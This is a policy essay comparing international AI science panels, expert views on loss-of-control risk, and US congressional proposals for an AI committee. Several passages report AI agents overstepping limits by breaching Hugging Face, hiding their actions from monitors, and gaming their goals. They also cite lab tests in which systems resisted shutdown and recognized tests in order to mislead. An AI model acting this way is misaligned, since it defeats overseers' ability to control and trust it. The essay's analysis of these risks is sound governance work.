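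The panel released the brief before editing it so that leaders at the General Assembly could have it, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Deadlines like this are useful because a late report may arrive after decisions have been made. But tight deadlines also leave less time for outside review, and Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

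The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists its sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. Its members did not investigate the breach themselves. This fits the panel's mandate to synthesize existing work and largely explains how quickly it worked. But the panel can be quick only when someone else has already obtained the facts. If OpenAI had refused METR access, the members would have had to rely mostly on what the two companies chose to publish.

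### What each procedure gains and loses

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | An elected bureau, from nominations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Governments' part in the text | Comments on drafts and approval of the summary | Comments through nominated advisers | None |
| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors together | The chair | The 40 members |
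| What happens to dissent | Negotiation; governments can have objections recorded | Footnotes or an appendix | A general notice that members need not endorse every point |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | 13 months | One year planned |
| Shorter reports | Special reports, over two years or more | Two updates in late 2025 | Briefs, the first in two months |

The IPCC's timetable would be too slow for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the tasks would become about a thousand times longer in six years. A yearly report can also be out of date within months. For example, the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out before the breach of Hugging Face that July.

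Governments have less control over both AI panels than over the IPCC, since no delegate can delete a sentence about a company from their country. But governments can still influence the UN panel, because they appoint its members, can decide in 2027 whether to continue its mandate, and in some cases finance it. The Safety Report depends heavily on one country for its administration and on one person for its final text.

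Sharing a chair also makes the two bodies less independent of each other. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the panel's July report cites that edition repeatedly. Agreement between the two bodies therefore does not give policymakers two separate confirmations.

The AI panels give up the commitment that governments make when they argue over every line of a summary, as they do for climate reports. A government that has done this has some trouble dismissing the summary later, although the events of 2018 show that it can try. The United States could reject the UN's AI panel without saying which of its findings were wrong.

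Line-by-line approval would probably not have solved this. Because it requires consensus, it would have given the United States and China a veto over each statement about their own companies. Governments might have spent months on the brief about Hugging Face and ended with very little text. Footnotes, as the Oxford group suggested, would be easier to try. Governments could record their objections without changing the scientists' wording, and readers would at least learn which findings governments disputed.

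### Does the UN's definition of AI hide human responsibility?

Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, the researcher Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to how its members had defined their subject. His evidence was a comparison with earlier definitions:

| Definition | Mention of human choices |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | AI works toward "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
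| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit"; both earlier phrases are gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Designed to operate" returns; "human-defined" does not |
| UN panel, 2026 | AI systems "perceive, learn and act"; no objectives or designers |

Salvaggio argued that governments will borrow this language and, because the definition leaves out people, will focus on what machines do instead of what companies decide. He connected the omission to Bengio's concern with existential risk. He argued that warnings about extremely powerful AI also serve as free advertising for the companies that sell it.

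Salvaggio is right about the wording, but its effects are less certain. A law can define a technology without naming its makers and still impose duties on them. The EU AI Act's definition omits "human-defined" objectives, but the act places obligations on the companies that develop AI systems and the organizations that use them. The panel did not dispute such obligations. Salvaggio himself quotes a line from its report that calls "design and deployment decisions" the primary drivers of harm.

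Describing a system's unintended behavior does not excuse the company behind it, which may have been careless in failing to anticipate that behavior. In the September brief, panel members said that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behavior, and that this behavior followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. They also discussed using civil liability to make companies pay for unsafe activity, and the difficulties of doing so, such as proving what caused the harm.

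Tucker and colleagues were not satisfied with that disclaimer. They pointed to a passage suggesting that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. Such language can lead readers to imagine motives that the evidence cannot establish. But if investigators treated the agents' messages only as plausible text, as Tucker and colleagues prefer, they would lose evidence they need. The messages helped METR work out what the agents were trying to do, whatever was going on inside them.

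The advertising argument is weaker, because a warning can help a company's sales and still be true, and a government has to examine the evidence either way. Salvaggio's point about objectives deserves more attention from the panel. Developers choose what to reward during training, and the September brief explains how badly chosen rewards can lead an AI system to pursue the wrong goal. A definition that mentioned objectives and who sets them would therefore suit the panel's concerns better. Members could add a sentence about this in 2027.

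### What governments did with the reports

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second shortly before one in India. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026) summarizes a session at the Indian summit where Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the head of Britain's AI Security Institute discussed the second edition with Bengio. Neither summit led to a treaty. The countries' advisers are also supposed to promote the findings at home, but it is hard to tell from outside how much they have done.

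The report has had some influence through the people who wrote it. Two of its 2026 contributors, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, had earlier helped write the California working group's report, which cited the international report's first edition and informed SB 53. This gave the international report a more direct route into legislation than any summit did.

When Guterres presented the UN panel's preliminary report, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The report's main official audience was the two-day Geneva dialogue, which had no power to make rules. Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI on September 23, two days after the panel released its brief. Governments do not have to answer either of the international panels the way British ministers have to answer a select committee.

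Governments are not yet supposed to have agreed on anything in the UN process. The resolution requires the co-chairs of the second dialogue, to be held in New York in May 2027, to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, during which the General Assembly may decide whether the panel continues.

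## How far these bodies have agreed on the danger

By late 2026, most official bodies that had examined loss of control over AI accepted that it was possible. They had not agreed on how likely it was or when it might happen, and the UN's scientific panel had told governments that no reliable estimate exists. The way each body reports its members' disagreements also affects how united the experts appear.

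### Four ways to report a disagreement

A body that wants every member to support its report has to drop or soften any claim that one of them rejects. The National Security Commission on AI and the House task force worked roughly this way. The Warnock Committee let its majority write the report and printed signed dissents at the end. The International AI Safety Report describes the range of expert opinion. Climate scientists at the IPCC give their main findings a confidence level, based on how much evidence they have and how well it agrees, and add a probability where they can. They use "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90 percent.

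Suppose a body has ten members. Six put the chance of losing control of an AI system within ten years at 0.5 percent, three put it at 10 percent and one at 50 percent.

| Method | What the members might write | What readers would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | AI may bring serious risks that deserve further study | That the members disagree at all |
| Majority with dissent | Loss of control is very unlikely, but four members disagree and explain why | How far apart the four are, unless they write separately |
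| Range of views | Some experts consider it implausible and others consider it likely | That the doubters are the larger group |
| Stated confidence | Very unlikely, with low confidence | That one member expects even odds |

A single number would not represent the members' views well, because their median estimate is 0.5 percent and their average is 8.3 percent. Words for probability can also mislead. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people reading IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean well under 90 percent. They interpreted the phrase more accurately when the number appeared next to it.

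In their July 2026 report, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel could poll its 40 members anonymously and publish the spread of answers with the reasons behind them. Readers would learn much more from that, and no member would have to defend a number in public.

### What each body said

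| Date | Body | On loss of control or extinction | On likelihood or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | More general AI may bring "new concerns and risks", so the government should monitor it | No estimate |
| August 2023 | Commons science committee, interim report | Lists an "existential challenge" among 12, because some people consider AI a major threat to human life | Takes no position |
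| February 2024 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Takes existential risk seriously enough to want agreed warning signs | "Almost certain" not to materialize within three years, "highly likely" not to within ten |
| December 2024 | House task force | None of its 15 chapters is about loss of control | No estimate |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Experts' views of the next several years run from implausible to likely |
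| June 2025 | California working group | Some harms could be "potentially irreversible"; evidence on loss of control had grown since March | Unsure whether those who fear the most extreme risks are right |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, second edition | Current systems still lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | Uncertain, but potentially severe |
| July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report | Reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking" | The risk grows as systems get more freedom to act; no number |
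| September 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, brief on the breach | The breach illustrates one route to loss of control | No reliable estimate |
| November 2026 | Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Britain lacks legal controls on training and the power to halt a model | Argues from gaps in the law, not from a forecast |

The two national bodies in the United States said the least about the danger. The National Security Commission finished its work before ChatGPT existed, and its members worried more about AI starting a war by accident. They wanted the government to declare that only a human can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The House task force had less reason to say so little, since senators had heard testimony about catastrophic risk the year before. Its 24 members needed a text that both parties could accept, which probably discouraged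 them from taking up a subject that divided the experts.

Only the Lords gave a timetable, judging it "highly likely" that no existential disaster would occur within a decade. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. If the Lords meant it that way, they were leaving a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a disaster. Many people were alarmed when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave a similar figure in September 2026, more than 10 percent within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such numbers are not based on data. She then restated Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", which shortened it to about four years.

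The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described three groups of experts. Some thought loss of control implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. The report did not indicate whether the groups were the same size. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues repeated that current systems could not yet pose this risk. They also reported that models more often recognize when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This weakens their conclusion about current systems, which depends partly on such tests.

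### The UN panel's brief on the breach

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the breach of Hugging Face as an unusually clear example, from outside the laboratory, of one way people could lose control of AI, which is that capable agents might pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. From the incident itself, the panel concluded only that greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide what they do. It discussed separately what more capable agents might do in the future.

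The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report, although Bengio helped lead both. In the Safety Report, the term means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The breach does not meet that definition, because OpenAI's staff stopped the agents. The UN panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents came much closer to that, since at least eight days passed between the break-in and the alarm. The different definitions partly explain why the Safety Report says that current systems cannot pose the risk and the later brief does not.

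The panel wrote that some experts find human extinction or marginalization plausible, while others dismiss both as highly unlikely. It did not say how many experts are on each side or which side has the better arguments, and it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

They also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign of safety, because success in stopping weak agents is poor evidence that people can control strong ones. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that people will and will not be able to control much more capable agents. Today's agents are still fairly easy to stop, so the official gave OpenAI a 95 percent chance of succeeding if people will be able to control the more capable ones, and a 90 percent chance if they will not. Learning that OpenAI did succeed should raise the official's confidence in future control only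 from 50 percent to about 51.

The agents' misbehavior is not decisive evidence for the pessimists, either. Tucker and colleagues argued that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the setup, in which the builders gave the agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly. They also thought the panel's neutral tone about extinction still served to justify concern, when corporate liability alone was reason enough to act. Their explanation accounts well for the cheating but is less reassuring about the concealment, because a company that relies on monitoring needs to know when agents will try to defeat it, whatever the cause.

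People speaking about the panel's work have sometimes gone beyond its text. At the July launch, Bengio said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That is true, but science can guarantee very little about any powerful technology, so the finding that nobody has reliable methods of control is more informative. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quoted António Guterres at the same event: "We can no longer say we did not know." But the panel's position two months later was that nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are.

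Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. These links are a reason to ask for members' full declarations of interest, but by themselves they don't cast much doubt on the account of the breach, which anyone can compare with what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR published.

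### Possible, likely, soon, and what to do

These bodies agree most widely that the hazard is possible. In 2023 the Commons committee reported only that some people believed this. Three years later, 40 scientists from every region of the world described a mechanism for it and a real case in which parts of that mechanism had operated. Concern has also spread beyond AI specialists. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could wipe out humanity before 2100. The commission's finding on AI concerns misuse by people and does not address loss of control.

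These bodies do not agree as closely on how likely a disaster is. The Lords committee considered one highly unlikely within ten years, while the others that addressed the question either reported a range of opinion or said they could not tell. None has published a calculation, and it is unclear what inputs they could have used.

Timing is harder still, because giving a date adds a further claim. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, pointed out that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that companies will deploy them and that they will defeat every safeguard and kill everyone by then. Each step needs its own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can also mislead, since the steps may be linked. For example, a system able to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next.

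The bodies differ on how likely the dangers are, but they agree more on what to do. The California group and the Commons business committee both wanted incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and some outside check on companies' claims. The UN panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. It noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is an argument for pooling reports. There was less support for measures that would stop a company from building a model. The House task force preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies, and none of the bodies in the table asked for a general halt to AI development.

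Agreement has grown mainly because researchers have observed more of the behavior that theorists predicted. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, along with signs that leading systems can recognize a test and produce misleading results. Related behavior then occurred outside a laboratory exercise, in the breach. These findings bear on whether AI systems will deceive people and break rules, but they are much weaker evidence that a system could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

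There are fewer independent judgments than bodies that agree, partly because Bengio helps lead both international panels. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board also warned, in a brief on AI deception, that such deception could lead to loss of control, but the brief's further reading includes the International AI Safety Report and another paper by Bengio.

### What researchers and forecasters think

Surveys include people whom no government selected. The largest is Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent of those invited took part. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Yet about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

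These numbers are unsteady. The median estimate was 5 percent for AI causing human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power, but 10 percent in a different group asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, which includes it. Respondents apparently reacted to the mention of a mechanism, so the survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that the chance is 5 or 10 percent.

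Professional forecasters have rated the danger much lower. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people spend several months debating threats to humanity and estimating how likely they were. Of these, 89 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 percent.

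However, the superforecasters predicted AI's progress poorly. They had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to reject their view of what would happen next. The institute found that participants with better short-term accuracy did not hold systematically different views on extinction.

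The institute then tried to find out why people disagree. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Hardly anyone had changed their mind. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the skeptics mostly expected change to come slowly enough for people to adapt. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, the estimates were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

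In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. So some experts who doubt the danger may not have heard one of the main arguments for it, though they could still have good reasons for their doubt.

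All four exercises took place before the Hugging Face breach. Repeating their questions now would show whether the breach changed experts' minds, and either international panel could commission the work cheaply.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have made the most developed case. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt a technology and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguished capability from power, arguing that an AI system can do harm only through the access people give it. Companies can therefore limit the harm with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cutoffs, and safety does not depend on giving the model the right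 goals. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse by concentrating AI in fewer hands.

Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier argued that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate the risk of a rocket failure from a theory of how parts fail. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgment. Both men worked on the 2026 Safety Report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so its statements on loss of control did not come only from people who share Bengio's fears.

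Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, made a related complaint with a standard formula from risk analysis:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost. For extinction, that is every human life from then on, a loss so large that multiplying it by almost any values for hazard and vulnerability gives a result that looks alarming. The argument then depends entirely on the hazard and on people's vulnerability to it. Benthall objected that "AI" is far too vague a name for a hazard, and he thought more ordinary losses were far more likely.

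The breach supports part of the skeptics' case. The UN panel itself accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, and better isolation might have prevented the breach. But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that companies will use the familiar methods, and one of the world's leading AI companies did not use them well enough. Slow adoption also offers little protection here, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company during testing, before any customer had adopted them, and a laboratory can give its own agents wide access as quickly as it likes.

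The skeptics have a stronger case when they criticize numerical estimates of the risk. These estimates are too unreliable to justify basing a law on the difference between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction. But they could be too low as well as too high, so their unreliability does not show that the chance is tiny.

### Evidence that comes too late

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that those that wait for conclusive proof could miss their chance to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues described the same "evidence dilemma" a little more evenly, since they also gave weight to the risk that a government acting too early could entrench rules that do not work or even do harm.

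Part of the difficulty is that AI systems improve quickly while researchers are studying them. If a careful study takes 18 months from design to publication, the software tasks that leading systems can complete would become six to 23 times as long in that time, at the doubling rates the UN panel cites. The second Safety Report covered only evidence published before December 2025 and came out at least two months later.

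The evidence is also hard to obtain, even given time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. Some evidence would come only from the disaster itself. The California working group compared this with nuclear weapons, noting that nobody needs to watch one explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison is only partly right, because physicists had a well-tested theory of the explosion and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI.

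The UN panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and tracking of how systems behave after release. These would produce some evidence sooner, if companies cooperate or the law makes them. Governments could also decide in advance what they would do if particular evidence appeared, which is why the Lords committee wanted agreed warning signs. For example, if a model evaded its monitors in most attempts, the company would have to stop using it internally until outsiders had checked a fix. Without such a decision, legislators may spend the time after each warning arguing about whether it justifies action.

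### Whether governments should wait for consensus

The United Nations University (2025) examined the history of scientific consensus bodies and concluded that they may help countries with new technologies, but only if they are well structured and suited to their purpose. This does not mean that governments should wait for a consensus before they act.

The history of the ozone layer suggests that governments can act on a danger before scientists agree about its cause. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of chemicals called CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 but were still arguing about what caused it. The decisive measurements came from research flights that were under way as the diplomats met. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments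 tightened it to a full phaseout. In climate policy, scientific agreement has not been enough. Scientists have agreed for decades that people are warming the planet, and emissions have continued to rise.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Substitutes for CFCs were within reach, and no government thought it would lose a war by giving up CFCs. The two cases are similar in that a few companies made most of the chemicals, just as a few companies make the leading AI models.

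How much agreement a measure needs depends largely on its cost. As a rough rule, a measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss and by the share of the danger that the measure removes. If an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, a reporting system that costs $100 million a year and removes 1 percent of the danger is worthwhile when the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. A pause that costs $500 billion a year and removes half of the danger is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how two people could disagree tenfold about the danger and both support the reporting system. The same reasoning helps explain why the bodies converged on incident reports and not on pauses.

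The rule does not work for extinction, because if the loss has no limit, even the faintest chance of it would justify any measure, however costly. The same argument could apply to almost any new technology. Before they accept very costly measures, legislators can reasonably ask for more, such as a plausible mechanism, observed behavior that fits it and an account of why cheaper measures would fail. The evidence from 2026 partly meets the first two requirements. The third is harder to judge because governments have hardly tried cheaper measures.

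Requiring consensus on the likelihood of a disaster before acting would effectively give a veto to whoever is least worried, including companies that profit from delay. It would also be one-sided, because companies can build the next system even though experts have not agreed that the most capable ones will stay under control. Broad agreement that the hazard is real is a more sensible condition, and it now exists. The measures taken should place a burden proportionate to the uncertainty and have a fixed date for review.

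## Proposals for a new congressional body on AI

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Senate's party leaders to create a committee devoted to AI, writing that Congress "does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts" before responding to it. By the end of November, others had proposed a joint committee of both chambers, a commission that would include AI companies, and a permanent regulator. Some members thought Congress already knew enough to pass a law, while President Trump saw no need for it to act.

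### What each proposal would create

Senator Gallego wants a Senate select committee on AI with subpoena power and with members and leaders from both parties. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, it would start with the new Congress in January 2027 and recommend legislation. It would cover national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections, critical infrastructure and AI's energy demand, and would study how to adopt safeguards without losing the American lead. The 2024 House task force had about as broad a mandate and made 89 recommendations, but Congress has not enacted them as a package.

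*Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that by November Gallego was describing a more powerful body, a single select committee that he told an interviewer could write laws within six months. When senators vote to create a select committee, they decide whether it may send bills to the floor. Without that power, the committee would have to persuade the chairs of existing committees to take up its ideas.

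Other Democrats had similar plans. On September 29, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked his party's leaders in a letter to consider one that would complement existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu pitched the idea privately to Democratic leaders, Solender reported, so the powers he has in mind are not public. His 2023 bill would have created a commission of outside experts. A select committee would instead consist of legislators, but the House could create it in a single vote.

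The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a joint committee with a much narrower subject, the danger of automated AI R&D, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It considers this danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Jordan Tama's research suggests that a narrow mandate helps a commission, and it may help a committee too. The subject also suits a body with subpoena power, because a few companies hold most of the evidence. Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen also wants a joint committee, but one that would examine AI generally and draft bipartisan legislation, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026).

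Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the secretary of commerce and now a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, wants outsiders at the table. Baird proposed a commission made up of the leaders of congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. It would report first after six months and answer four questions:

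- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it have or urgently need?
- What are the duties of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international alliances are most urgent, and what should the United States agree with China?

Baird hoped that a commission would get Congress ready to regulate by the spring of 2027. She cited as one precedent a task force convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she then ran. The task force took six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its recommendations. The task force was private and did not have to wait for Congress to create it, so it is better evidence that experts can work quickly than that a congressional commission would.

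Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposed a permanent agency with five members in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The agency could investigate, make binding rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Companies would have to report to it regularly. It might also have to publish an assessment of the dangers within 90 days, perhaps with a classified version. Sunstein left open whether the agency should license AI models and whether AI companies should fund it.

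He would prefer commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss at will, but recent Supreme Court decisions probably rule that out. Sunstein suggested that the president could publicly promise not to fire them without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. A president who opposed AI regulation could therefore remove any commissioner who did the job diligently.

| | Gallego's select committee | Joint select committee on automated AI R&D | Public-private commission | AI Regulatory Commission |
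|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Senators from both parties | Legislators from both chambers | Committee leaders, former officials, companies, public interest groups, experts | Five commissioners |
| Subpoena power | Yes | If the two chambers grant it | Not mentioned | General power to investigate |
| Power to write bills | Recommendations in September; "laws" by November | If the two chambers grant it | No; advises Congress | No, but can make binding rules |
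| Access to company information | By subpoena | Depends on its subpoena power | From developers who take part | Required disclosures and reports |
| Deadline | Six months to write laws, by Gallego's estimate | For Congress to set | First report in six months | Report on dangers within 90 days |
| Lifespan | From January 2027, for as long as the Senate decides | For Congress to set | Temporary | Permanent |
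| Who must approve it | The Senate | Both chambers | Both chambers and the president | Both chambers and the president |

The last row may matter most. Congress normally has to pass a law to create a commission or an agency, and Trump could veto it. The Senate can create a select committee by itself, and the two chambers can create a joint one without the president. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but even with 56 they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. In the House, a simple majority would be enough.

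If the commission lacks subpoena power, it will depend on what companies choose to share, as the UN panel does. Baird would include developers as members. This might bring in more information, but it would also give companies a say in advice about their own regulation.

### From the September recess to the new majority

When Coxon's warning reached Congress, the House had four working days left before the November elections and faced a six-week recess. Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session, which would have required leaders to change that schedule, but Solender found no sign that they considered the matter pressing. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said on September 13 that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Many of his colleagues were already talking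 about 2027, and Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, called AI one of the party's top priorities for the next Congress.

Republicans were divided. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) contrasted this with Trump's view that Congress had no role. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also called Trump's opposition to regulation an obstacle.

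Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control on January 3, 2027. House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11 (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*). As of September he had not decided whether to pursue a select committee on AI, and he had apparently still not announced a decision by early December. Most of the people who spoke to Solender thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of happening.

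AI became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Van Hollen announced on November 12 that he would challenge Chuck Schumer, and argued that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. A week later, Hickenlooper wrote to both men asking for a plan they could carry out from the first day. Van Hollen included the joint committee in his reply. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that the senator had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on comprehensive legislation, but did not mention a new body. According to a count Giella cited, 16 senators publicly supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen. Three others opposed Schumer without naming an alternative, and about 31 had not made their position clear.

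The two candidates agree on legislation, but only Van Hollen has committed to a new committee. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating the fastest way to set rules for AI. Schumer tried to speed up the process in 2023 with his private forums.

House Democrats also have their own AI commission. Representative Zoe Lofgren's office (2025) announced that Jeffries was setting it up to meet throughout 2026, with Lieu as one of three co-chairs. Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, are additional co-chairs. Before the election, Lieu told the Miami Herald that the group would propose a framework to Jeffries by the end of the year. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, preferred to rely on the Energy and Commerce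 Committee. Lofgren and Pallone may also prefer to rely on existing committees, since a strong select committee would probably take over some of their committees' work.

### Rivalry with existing committees

Some House members have privately complained that a select committee would clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. The complaint is partly about status, but there is also a practical problem. AI affects banking, defense, health care, schools and courts, and a committee that knows AI well may know little about those fields. If it could send bills to the floor on all of them, it would often overrule colleagues who understood the subject better.

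Gallego replies that the present division of work slows the Senate down. In November he blamed the institution for this, not the age of its members, The Phoenix Focal reported. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen are less confrontational. Hickenlooper wants a committee that complements the others, and Van Hollen would also strengthen the existing committees' oversight of AI. Even the senior committee Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supports a select committee, to save other staff the work.

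Disputes over earlier select committees have ended in different ways. In 2019 House Democrats created one on climate change, but gave it no power to issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor after senior colleagues objected to a rival committee. It published a plan of more than 500 pages the next year without Republican support, and Republicans closed it when they took over the House in 2023.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cannot send bills to the floor either, but it has had more success. In March 2024 its leaders introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and it became law in April. A select committee on AI could work this way if its leaders involved the chairs of the relevant committees early in the drafting. But the TikTok bill had the advantage of targeting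 one company, whose owner members of both parties already distrusted.

### Duplication

Congress already has plenty of advice on AI, including the reports of a national security commission and a House task force, a Senate roadmap, and testimony from dozens of hearings. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. From January, Democratic chairs will have subpoena power, so existing committees could demand OpenAI's logs without waiting for a new one.

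The proposers' best reply is that none of the earlier AI bodies could compel anyone to hand over evidence, and that committees with many responsibilities are easily distracted. For example, in the tracker that Hendrix and Jackson keep of investigations lawmakers have promised, the entries for November 22 and 23 were about Nvidia, whose board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump intervened. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into the company and the Commerce Department. That investigation may well be justified, but it will take staff time that could have gone to the Hugging Face breach. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported in December that Democrats still wanted to deal with both.

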